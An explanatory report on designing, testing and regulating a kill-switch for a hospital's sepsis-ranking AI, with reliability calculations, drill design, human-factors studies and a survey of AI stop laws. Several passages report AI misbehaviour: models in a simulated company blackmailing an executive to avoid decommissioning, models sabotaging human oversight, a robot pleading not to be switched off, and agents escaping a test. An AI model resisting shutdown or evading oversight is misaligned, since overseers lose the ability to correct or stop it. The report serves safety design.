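IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such devices into four safety integrity levels, each ten times as demanding as the one below. Level 2 requires a probability of dangerous failure on demand between 0.001 and 0.01, so this switch only just reaches it. According to *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), this measure applies only to devices needed no more than once a year. For a ward with two real emergencies a year, the standard instead uses the number of dangerous failures per hour, and a rate of 0.000002 reaches only level 1.

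Lundteigen and Rausand use the same fault rate to show that about 56 yearly tests would pass, on average, before one found a fault. But with 40 wards, the hospital should expect to find about seven broken switches in ten years. Each will have been broken for about six months, on average, when the test finds it.

A second way to halt the system helps if either one is enough. On the ward, the relay could cut the cable if the gateway failed to close. If the two failed independently, the chance that both were broken would average (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.0001. In practice, some causes disable both, such as a burst pipe, a shared power supply or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers write the share of faults with a common cause as β, and the formula becomes

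((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

With β at 10%, independent faults contribute 0.00008 and shared ones 0.00088, so shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the 0.00096 total. The table compares several arrangements with the same fault rate. Its last column gives only the numerical range each result falls in, since an actual rating also depends on how carefully the makers designed the device.

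| Arrangement | Chance of failure when needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.0088 | 2 |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.00073 | 3 |
| Two channels, yearly test, no shared causes | 0.0001 | 3 |
| Two channels, yearly test, 10% shared | 0.00096 | 3 |
| Two channels, yearly test, 15% shared | 0.0014 | 2 |

The 10% figure may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested that 11% to 20% of failures are shared, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain kinds of equipment. The data also come from groups of similar devices. A software gateway and a spring-loaded relay have less in common than two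 identical valves, which is a good reason to make the second channel a different kind of device.

The table also suggests that the hospital should start with monthly tests. A single channel tested monthly does slightly better than two channels with 10% shared faults tested yearly, and it needs no extra equipment.

That holds only if the monthly test finds every fault. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) deals with tests that detect some faults and miss others. When the nurse presses the button each month, a blank screen shows that the gateway closed, but the relay behind it may still be welded shut. If the monthly test misses a fifth of the faults and a complete test is done every five years, the faults the monthly test finds contribute 0.0006 to the probability of failure, and the ones it misses contribute 0.0088. The total is about 0.0093,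 slightly higher than with one complete test a year.

Repair time can add more risk than hidden faults. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that include it. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, two channels tested yearly have a hidden-failure probability of about 0.00003. If both channels are out of service whenever either needs a month-long repair, and the equipment keeps running, repairs add about 0.0015, more than fifty times as much. If the equipment stops during repairs, they add nothing. A ward whose switch is away for repair should therefore turn off at least the automatic orders until the switch is back.

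### Faults that the formula leaves out

The formula describes parts that fail at random, such as relays and power supplies. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the time it is installed. If the gateway's program mishandles command number 100,000, it will do so every time. A second gateway running the same program would fail at the same moment, so the shared fraction would be 100%. More frequent tests would not help unless one of them used that command number. Careful design and machine-checked proofs, such as those for parts of the Unfireable Safety Kernel, can remove some of these faults, but they do not give a failure rate to put into the formula.

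An intruder who wants the sepsis program to keep running will disable the switch just before the nurse needs it. The switch is then almost certain to be broken at that moment, however rarely its parts fail. A hospital that receives a figure of 0.0088 from a manufacturer should therefore ask separately what an intruder would have to reach to disable the switch.

### What drills can show

Drills test hardware, software and staff together. As with the 300 pulse readings checked before a restart, 300 successful drills in a row put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A switch that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 drills without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If every drill succeeds, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of drills. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

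With monthly drills on 40 wards, the hospital would reach 300 drills in seven and a half months. Confirming the failure rate of 0.00096 calculated for two channels would take more than 3,000 drills without a failure, or about six and a half years. Drills can therefore rule out a bad switch, but the hospital has to rely on calculation for very low failure rates.

The total for the building can also hide a ward where the switch often fails. If ward 7 has completed its 12 drills for the year without a failure, the hospital can rule out only a failure rate above about 22% for that ward. A loose cable that interrupts one stop in ten would probably go unnoticed there for months. The total is also weak evidence about a gateway whose software has since been updated, because the earlier drills tested a different program.

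Easy drills give an equally misleading figure. If every drill takes place at ten in the morning, with a manager beside the panel and a nurse who has just signed in, 300 successes show only that the switch works in those conditions. Some drills should happen at night, near the end of a session, with an agency nurse in charge, with the network cable unplugged, or while the ordering program is flooding the gateway with messages. The hospital also needs to define success beforehand. On the night when pulse readings shifted by one bed, the panel failed to read the nurse's key on the first attempt. If success means a halt within ten seconds of the first attempt, that use of the switch was a failure even though the AI stopped.

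### Where the time goes

That night, the faulty ranking was on the screen for 249 seconds before the notice replaced it. The nurse first touched the panel after 231 seconds. A faster network could have saved about a second, but a screen that made the fault easier to see might have saved two or three minutes.

The time to halt has five stages, and each needs its own test. During testing, the ward's screen shows a copy of the ranking with a planted fault. A second team follows the real ranking elsewhere, as in the fallback exercises.

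| Stage | From | To | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The fault appears on the screen | Someone remarks on it | Plant a fault without telling the shift which day it will come |
| Deciding | The remark | A hand on the panel | Have an observer time it, and ask afterwards what caused any delay |
| Authenticating | The first touch | The panel accepts the person | Include expired sessions, worn keys and gloved hands |
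| Transmitting | The command leaves the panel | The gateway shuts | Repeat with the cable unplugged, when the halt should take at most 10 seconds |
| Confirming | The gateway shuts | The nurse knows that the AI has stopped | Send an order for a fictional patient and check at the laboratory that it never arrives |

The last test takes place at the laboratory, in case a forgotten route bypasses the gateway. The nurse also needs to know whether the button has worked, because a nurse who sees no response may start pulling out cables. Passengers likewise climbed out of a train partly inside a tunnel at Clapham Common on the London Underground in 2023, ten years after a similar evacuation at Holland Park. About 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out by themselves, according to Perez, and investigators thought a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have contributed.

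The hospital should also time the whole sequence in one go, because the stages affect each other. For example, a nurse who is unsure about the decision may be slower with the key. The slow cases are more useful than the average. If nine stops take one minute each and the tenth takes half an hour, the average is just under four minutes, which isn't how long any of them took.

These drills cannot fully test the decision to press the switch, because a nurse who suspects a drill knows that pressing it is the right answer and that no patient will suffer as a result. Evidence about how staff make that decision in practice has to come from real incidents.

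### Harmful AI that nobody stopped

Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms from AI systems. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read roughly 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. They recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and what could have. Perez settled their disagreements by applying rules written in advance and by reviewing hard cases himself. After he set aside incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained.

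In 972 of the cases, or about 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In one case, a security robot knocked down a small child in a shopping centre and then continued its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop.

Institutions carried out most of the 241 stops that happened. Companies and other private bodies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. Only 32 stops used a technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill-switch".

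Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. Of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, 340 involved someone who had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, people lacked either the legal or institutional authority to stop the system or the technology to do so.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
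| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Authority was the missing element in 83% to 92% of cases of economic, societal and informational harm, while technology was the missing element in 80% of cases of physical harm. The physical group includes chatbots and similar systems, which were involved in 18 of the 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

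The 80% figure is fairly robust within the database. Settling the contested cases the other way would raise it to about 86%, and it is 83% among incidents that both models coded identically. But the database collects failures that became public. If a nurse noticed a bad ranking and turned the system off before anyone was harmed, journalists would probably not hear of it. The study therefore cannot show how often people successfully stop AI systems in general.

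The division between authority and technology is much less certain. Under Perez's rules, harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms counted as a lack of legal authority, and Claude cited that rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 cases in the authority column. Someone who thought that platforms lacked the technology to filter such content would divide the cases quite differently. Before Perez resolved their differences, the models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. When he rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen because they were hard or important, he changed five.

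The 340 incidents in which a stop was available but not used are probably the most relevant to the hospital. That number may be too high, because the rules placed many borderline cases in this group, but even half of it would be substantial. A gateway supplies the missing technology and a written list of people who may use it supplies the missing authority, but neither ensures that someone will press the button.

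### Escalators and unstable landings

People have failed to use working stops on older machines. *Hombre perdió la vida luego de quedar atrapado en escalera eléctrica*, from Noticias Caracol, reports that the man caught in the escalator near Boston in February 2026 lay there for about 22 minutes before a transit worker stopped it. It also reports the transit authority's statement that the escalator had no technical fault. Two riders were willing to help but did not reach for the stop button. Perez notes that they pulled at the man briefly before moving on. He also cites research on public fights in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten.

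The authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. Elevator World's *Un incident sur les escaliers mécaniques du MBTA ayant entraîné la mort* (2026) reports that on 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and another rider pressed the stop button. Perez gives the delay as about two minutes. The woman injured her hand. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that in June, passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone's loose clothing, and that the person was unhurt.

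The campaign may not explain the whole difference. The February accident happened shortly before five in the morning. In July, the person who pressed the button was just ahead of the woman on the escalator, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Riders may also have remembered the death better than any poster. Because the button was the same, the improvement must have come from the people or the circumstances.

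The hospital can cheaply apply the most plausible part of the lesson. Every nurse should press the real switch during training, because people under stress are more likely to do something they have done before. The notice beside the switch should say that staff on the list need nobody's permission. A poster about the AI's limitations would help less, since the riders could see that something was wrong.

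Training and permission are not always enough. Pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez, even though they know the rule, practise the manoeuvre and have full authority to carry it out. One likely reason is that most of these approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that continuing usually works. A nurse who has seen an odd ranking 20 times without harm to a patient has learned the same thing.

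The aviation industry responded with automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore. This suggests that the ward's written triggers for a stop should appear on the panel when they apply, not only in a binder. If a nurse enters bedside pulses that differ too much from those on the screen, the panel could display "Stop condition met" and sound a tone. The gateway could also hold the automatic orders until the nurse stops the AI or records a reason for continuing. Continuing would then take effort, as stopping does, whereas now it takes none.

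Staff take a warning less seriously when they have a familiar explanation for it. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators blamed a common problem with water in the pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The ward's stop warning should therefore have its own sound and give the readings that triggered it, such as "Bed 12: screen 118, bedside 74". If it sounds like every other alert from the same screen, staff will probably assume it has the usual cause.

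### Trusting a wrong ranking

A nurse has to doubt the AI before deciding to stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, can prevent that doubt. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast images with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

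Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors trained in using AI six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound. Neither experiment gave anyone a kill-switch, and both took place away from real patients. But they make it doubtful that a nurse will notice a faulty ranking just by looking at it.

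People can also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that is right, which Perez calls algorithm aversion. He adds that people's attention fades when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. In tests of whether AI models could sabotage human oversight, the models succeeded partly because the human evaluators had become inattentive and trusting. A sepsis ranking that is right for months creates the same conditions for inattention and trust.

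Next to each score, the screen could show the pulse, temperature and blood pressure used to calculate it, so that the nurse can check the ranking. A nurse who has just left bed 12, for example, could see that the pulse shown for that patient is wrong. The gateway would have to take these values from the patient records, not the ordering program, because a fault in the program could make both the score and the displayed values wrong. This would not expose an error in the records themselves, so the stop trigger uses a pulse measured at the bedside.

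It may help more to ask for a human judgement first. For one or two patients each shift, the screen could hide the score until the nurse has rated the patient as low, medium or high risk. This takes perhaps a minute, keeps nurses practised at judging risk and lets the hospital track how often they disagree with the model. If they usually disagree about one patient in ten and this rises to three in ten, something has changed in either the model or the nurses. With two ratings on each of three shifts a day, 40 wards would produce 240 comparisons daily, enough to reveal such a rise by the next morning.

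Training should include wrong rankings. If every practice session uses a working model, staff mostly learn that the model works. An instructor could show the nurse ten rankings, three of them with planted faults, and ask which ones to stop. The sound rankings are needed because otherwise the nurse could get full marks by stopping everything.

### When the machine asks to stay on

A person who believes a machine should stop may still hesitate because of something the machine says. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018), people completed tasks with a small humanoid robot and then had the chance to turn it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, and the rest took longer to turn it off than people whose robot had stayed silent.

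The participants were free to choose, and nothing bad would happen if the robot stayed on. A nurse with a sick patient has a much stronger reason to act. The robot's plea was also a poor argument, since it was only a statement of fear. A language model could generate a far better one, such as that six patients are above the threshold, the night shift is short of staff, and stopping the ranking now would put the patient in bed 12 at risk. All of this might be true.

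Language models have already produced pressure of this kind in tests. Perez describes an Anthropic experiment in which leading models, placed in a simulated company and facing decommissioning, blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. The researchers built the scenario to provoke such behaviour, and models often suspect they are being tested, so the figures do not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. The sepsis model returns only a number and cannot plead with anyone, but its successor might be able to.

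The stop panel should show nothing that the AI has written or can influence. This excludes pleas to keep it running, and also figures that depend on its output. The number in "6 patients above threshold will lose monitoring", for example, depends on the model's scores, so a faulty model could make stopping it look dangerous. The supplier should also be unable to add an "Are you sure?" pop-up, because it makes stopping harder.

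The AI may still request a stop by citing a fault from its short list, but it doesn't need a way to argue against one. The hospital has already considered what the ward loses when the ranking is off, and has chosen a fallback for that reason. The panel can display a fixed message that hospital staff wrote before any emergency: "This stops the sepsis ranking and automatic orders on ward 7. You do not need permission. Start paper scores."

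## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few laws require an AI system to have a kill-switch, and none covers everything the hospital needs. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, which can be a power for officials to order a halt, a duty on private parties to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to halt.

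The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU AI Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for stopping a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the disclosure that marks content as AI-made.

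The count slightly understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American statutes on companion chatbots, all addressing the same problem. Counting them as one would leave seven out of 28. The forty also include company policies and principles that nobody meant to be binding. Perez left out rules for activities that existed before AI, including those for share trading and weapons, which contain some of the clearest stop requirements.

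### Three requirements compared

The table below shows whether each instrument requires a stop that authorised people can use, keeps that stop out of the AI's control, and requires a record of its use. Besides the three laws, it covers an EU rule for firms that trade by algorithm (RTS 6), the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, and a bill before Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The last four rows cover voluntary guidance from NIST; ISO and IEC; Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC); and a group of national cyber-security agencies writing about operational technology.

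| Instrument | Stop for authorised people | Out of the AI's control | Use recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Only in a non-binding recital | General event logs |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60 | Recommended; officials can require its use | No rule | No rule |
| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | Duty to act after a serious incident, which can include suspension | No rule | The incident, but not specifically the stop |
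| EU trading rule RTS 6, Article 12 | Yes | No rule | Firms must be able to trace each order, but not the stop |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | General protection against tampering | No specific rule for stops |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes, for the largest developers | No design rule, but sabotage can lead to a government order | Model and operating data kept after a government order |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | Recommended | Not covered | Not covered |
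| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Recommended | Control comes from outside the system | No specific rule for stops |
| NCSC advice | Recommended | Recommends controls outside the model | Protected logs, immutable where possible |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Recommends human oversight and failsafes | No specific rule for the stop | No specific rule for stops |

None of these provisions expressly forbids an AI from triggering its own stop. Those that deal with interference by the AI cover only blocking or evading a halt. A hospital that wants to prevent the AI from triggering its own stop therefore has to write that requirement into its own specification and its contract with the supplier.

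### The EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the Act requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The duty applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

This duty falls on the sepsis model's supplier, which may know little about how the hospital has connected the model to its laboratory and screens. A button that stopped the model on the supplier's servers might still leave the last ranking on display and four blood tests in the queue. The Act does not define "safe state", so it is unclear whether such a button would comply. Under Article 13(3)(d), the supplier's instructions must describe the oversight measures, so the hospital can find out what the button stops before it buys the system.

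Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers, such as the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not require an identity check when someone presses the button. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or performance by exploiting weaknesses. This requirement could cover an attack on the switch.

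Recital 73 is the closest the Act comes to putting the stop control beyond the AI's reach. It calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own. This one would support a complaint about a model that ignored its stop button, but it would be of little help against a model that kept switching itself off, because that model would not be overriding any constraint.

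Article 26(5), which matters more to the ward, applies when the hospital has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must then suspend that use and inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. It does not need to be certain of the danger. A sharp difference between the pulse on the screen and the pulse at the bedside in two patients would probably be reason enough. The hospital's written triggers for a stop can therefore also show when the legal duty begins.

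National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but no public authority can switch it off directly. Perez notes that they can issue these orders even if the system complies with the Act. Where a system breaks the rules, the operator may have up to 15 working days to act. In those three weeks, a program that rescores its patients every five minutes would rescore them 6,048 times. These orders can take a bad product off the market, but a ward needs its own way to stop the system much sooner.

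The 2026 amendments postponed these rules, like the logging duties, to 2 December 2027 or, for products such as the sepsis model, probably to 2 August 2028. The hospital's duty to suspend should remain, because Article 26 is not among the articles the European Commission may limit.

The technical detail will come from a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting. Once the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Work on the AI standards has run late, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted a faster procedure meant to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. Without a listed standard, a supplier has to work out for itself what an adequate stop button is, and the hospital has no agreed test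 for checking it.

### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has contained an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 lets the science minister publish minimum protective measures, including emergency shutdown, and recommend that companies adopt them. The head of any central government agency may also ask someone who develops, uses or provides the technology to activate the shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

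A Korean hospital could receive such a request, because the article covers those who use the technology as well as those who build it. But the law only recommends having a shutdown function, so a hospital could be required to activate a switch it was never required to install. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body exercises it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds a power to order that a violation stop, but only after an investigation. The act also provides for research into how emergency shutdown might work.

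Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and help to resolve it. Government agencies can require a suspension when necessary. Healthcare systems that were already running have 18 months to comply, but the authorities can ask for their suspension in the meantime if they pose a risk of serious harm.

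Article 12 of the Vietnamese law applies once an incident has occurred, whereas the Korean power can be used before anyone is hurt. A ward nurse who noticed the shifted pulse readings early might have no serious incident to report, in which case the hospital would rely on its own rules for stopping the AI.

Neither country's provision requires a record of the stop itself. China's 2026 rules for AI services that imitate human companions come closer, though they would not cover a sepsis ranking. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat in such a service to limit or stop the service and store the relevant records.

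### American bills and California's order

The United States has no federal law that requires an AI kill-switch. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, numbered H.R. 9917, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require covered companies to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop a model from producing outputs
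- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider whether to also require milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether stopping a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

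The department could order a company to use these measures once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include cases where the AI sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer never intended, even if no damage results. The bill would therefore let the department intervene when an AI interferes with a switch, but it does not require developers to build the switch where the AI cannot reach it.

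After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this, for example by inspecting the site. These rules on evidence are stronger than the EU AI Act's rules for a stop, but they apply only when the government orders one. A company that used the switch on its own initiative would have to report any covered incident within 15 days, but the bill would not require a log of who stopped the system or why.

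The bill would not cover a hospital. It covers systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The supplier of a sepsis tool built on a large developer's model would probably fall below the revenue threshold too. An order against the large developer could still affect the ward, because it might remove the model on which the ranking depends.

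The bill may also miss the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes events during structured testing. A court might decide that agents that have escaped a test are no longer part of it, but the wording is open to dispute. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, someone would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

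Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers of advanced models to install a kill-switch, but would leave its use to the companies. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill-switch into "drug prescription analysis".

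Doctors who use prescription software should not have to build a switch for it, but somebody should know how to take its advice off the screen. If the software only displays a warning beside a prescription, an ordinary "off" setting and a notice may be enough. The case for a dedicated switch is much stronger if the software can order tests or change a dose without approval.

California has not required a switch either. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, told a state agency to report by 16 November on possible changes to the law. One possible change was a kill-switch for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, with an independent organisation checking on an ongoing basis that it works. None of the federal proposals above includes such outside checks, which matter because a switch can break without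 anyone noticing.

The resulting report recommends that developers of large AI systems show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. It also recommends letting state officials order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These recommendations are not binding until the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes a law.

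### Trading and weapons

Some older rules for particular activities are more exact. Article 12 of RTS 6 (Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can, as an emergency measure, immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Another article requires compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function or to be able to reach, at all times, someone who does.

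The trading rule covers work in progress, which the AI Act's stop-button requirement leaves vague. The equivalent on the ward would be a list of every blood test the program has ordered and a way to hold or cancel them all. Cancelling everything is more dangerous on a ward than in trading, since one of those tests may be for someone who has sepsis. Article 12 also has a gap, because cancelling pending orders does not by itself stop the algorithm from sending more. A firm needs to block new orders first, as the hospital's gateway does.

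The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 applies the department's ethical principles for AI to autonomous weapons. One principle is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The directive also requires the operator's controls to include clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off.

It also requires a weapon to end an attack or obtain further input from its operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. This is compatible with keeping the off-switch in human hands, because the weapon can stop itself without access to that switch. The weapon is only stopping at the limits of its authority, much as the sepsis model should return no score for a patient whose results are missing. Doing nothing is usually the safer error for a weapon,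 but on a ward it can leave a sick patient unnoticed.

### What the voluntary guidance adds

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. Item MANAGE 2.4 recommends having mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also says that organisations should assign the responsibilities for this and make sure people understand them. A hospital that has a kill-switch but hasn't decided who may use it would not meet this recommendation.

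ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) is a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It describes control as observing a system's state, moving it to another state, and transferring control between the system and whoever takes over. It also covers the resources that transfer takes and ways of testing it. This framework is useful for thinking about the nurse's position after pressing the switch. The nurse has to take over 15 patients whose scores are all in doubt, and the hospital can measure how long that takes.

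Under TS 8200, the controller can be an authorised person or another agent outside the system. The sepsis program therefore can't be its own controller, but the definition might allow a second AI to stop it. The hospital's rule is stricter because a monitoring AI can make the same mistakes as the model it monitors.

The NCSC's advice comes closest to covering all three of the hospital's requirements. The agency published it on 20 August 2026 as an interim measure until formal guidance replaces it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is mainly for organisations whose AI agents act largely independently. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its central recommendation, that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents immediately. This may mean cutting an agent's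 network access and its connection to the model, as well as ending its process.

The advice also warns against relying only on instructions to the AI or safeguards built into the model. Organisations should block network connections by default, give each agent its own identity, and make its credentials last for the shortest workable time. When they assess how much damage an agent could do, they should include any authenticated session it can use. They should also protect logs and, where possible, make them immutable. Together, these measures would make it much harder for an agent to reach a kill-switch, although the advice does not mention an agent pressing one.

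The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours and moving to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. The hospital could do the same with automatic blood test orders, so that many of its drills would take place before the program placed any orders at night.

The NCSC also joined other agencies, led by those of the United States and Australia, in publishing *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. It recommends keeping people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and building failsafes so that an AI can fail without disrupting essential operations. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions for the operators' equipment. The guidance fits a control room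 better than a hospital, but the sepsis service faces the same problem of how to keep working when the AI fails.

### Should a government be able to order a stop?

Most of the instruments above let the organisation that builds or uses the AI decide whether to stop it. The American proposals have started an argument about whether officials should be able to decide instead. Of two other bills, Kennedy's would give the government no role in pressing the switch. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

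Lieu argues for a formal power by citing the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. Lieu says officials had to improvise with a trade instrument that had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu argues that the government will intervene in an emergency anyway, so Congress should decide beforehand how it may do so. Even Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

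A company may also have a reason to delay shutting down a popular model, because it would lose revenue at once while much of the harm may fall on other people. Perez's study of incidents found that authority was missing more often than technology. Perez proposes emergency powers that would extend to the servers, chips and power supply on which AI runs, which no current instrument covers.

The table compares Korea's existing power with the two most detailed American proposals. The California entries are based on UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

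| | Korea, Article 60 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Head of any central agency | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting commerce and intelligence officials | State officials |
| When | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | After a covered incident | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control |
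| Limit on the measure | Must be necessary | Must be proportionate | Least restrictive measure that is sufficient |
| How a company can object | Show good cause | Ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court within 60 days | Ask a court for a temporary injunction |
| How the order ends | Not specified | Not specified, apart from a successful challenge | Officials rescind it once the danger has passed |

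Under the House bill, a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. Keeping the order in force is sensible if a dangerous system is still running, but a mistaken order could last for most of a week before anyone reviewed it. California's recommendations deal better with the end of an emergency, which matters because an order without an end date could keep a repaired system off indefinitely.

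A mistaken order could do a lot of harm because it would affect everyone who uses the model. Suppose 200 hospitals the size of the one in the example depend on the same large model for their sepsis rankings. If each has to score 600 patients by hand, the first round takes 8,000 nursing hours. A hospital that stops its own AI can call in agency nurses, but 200 hospitals looking for them on the same night cannot all get them. A government with this power should therefore have to consider the services that depend on a model, as the House bill partly requires, and those services still need their own fallback.

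Officials may also lack the information to choose the right way to stop an AI. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would need to find out, including where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped onto other companies' machines may require several organisations to act together. An order to the developer would not stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded and are running themselves.

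Finally, attackers could target the channel that carries the order. Under the House bill, the company would receive the order and carry it out. Officials would not get their own switch or direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. This is safer than a central switch, where one stolen key might shut down every major model at once, but someone could still forge an order.

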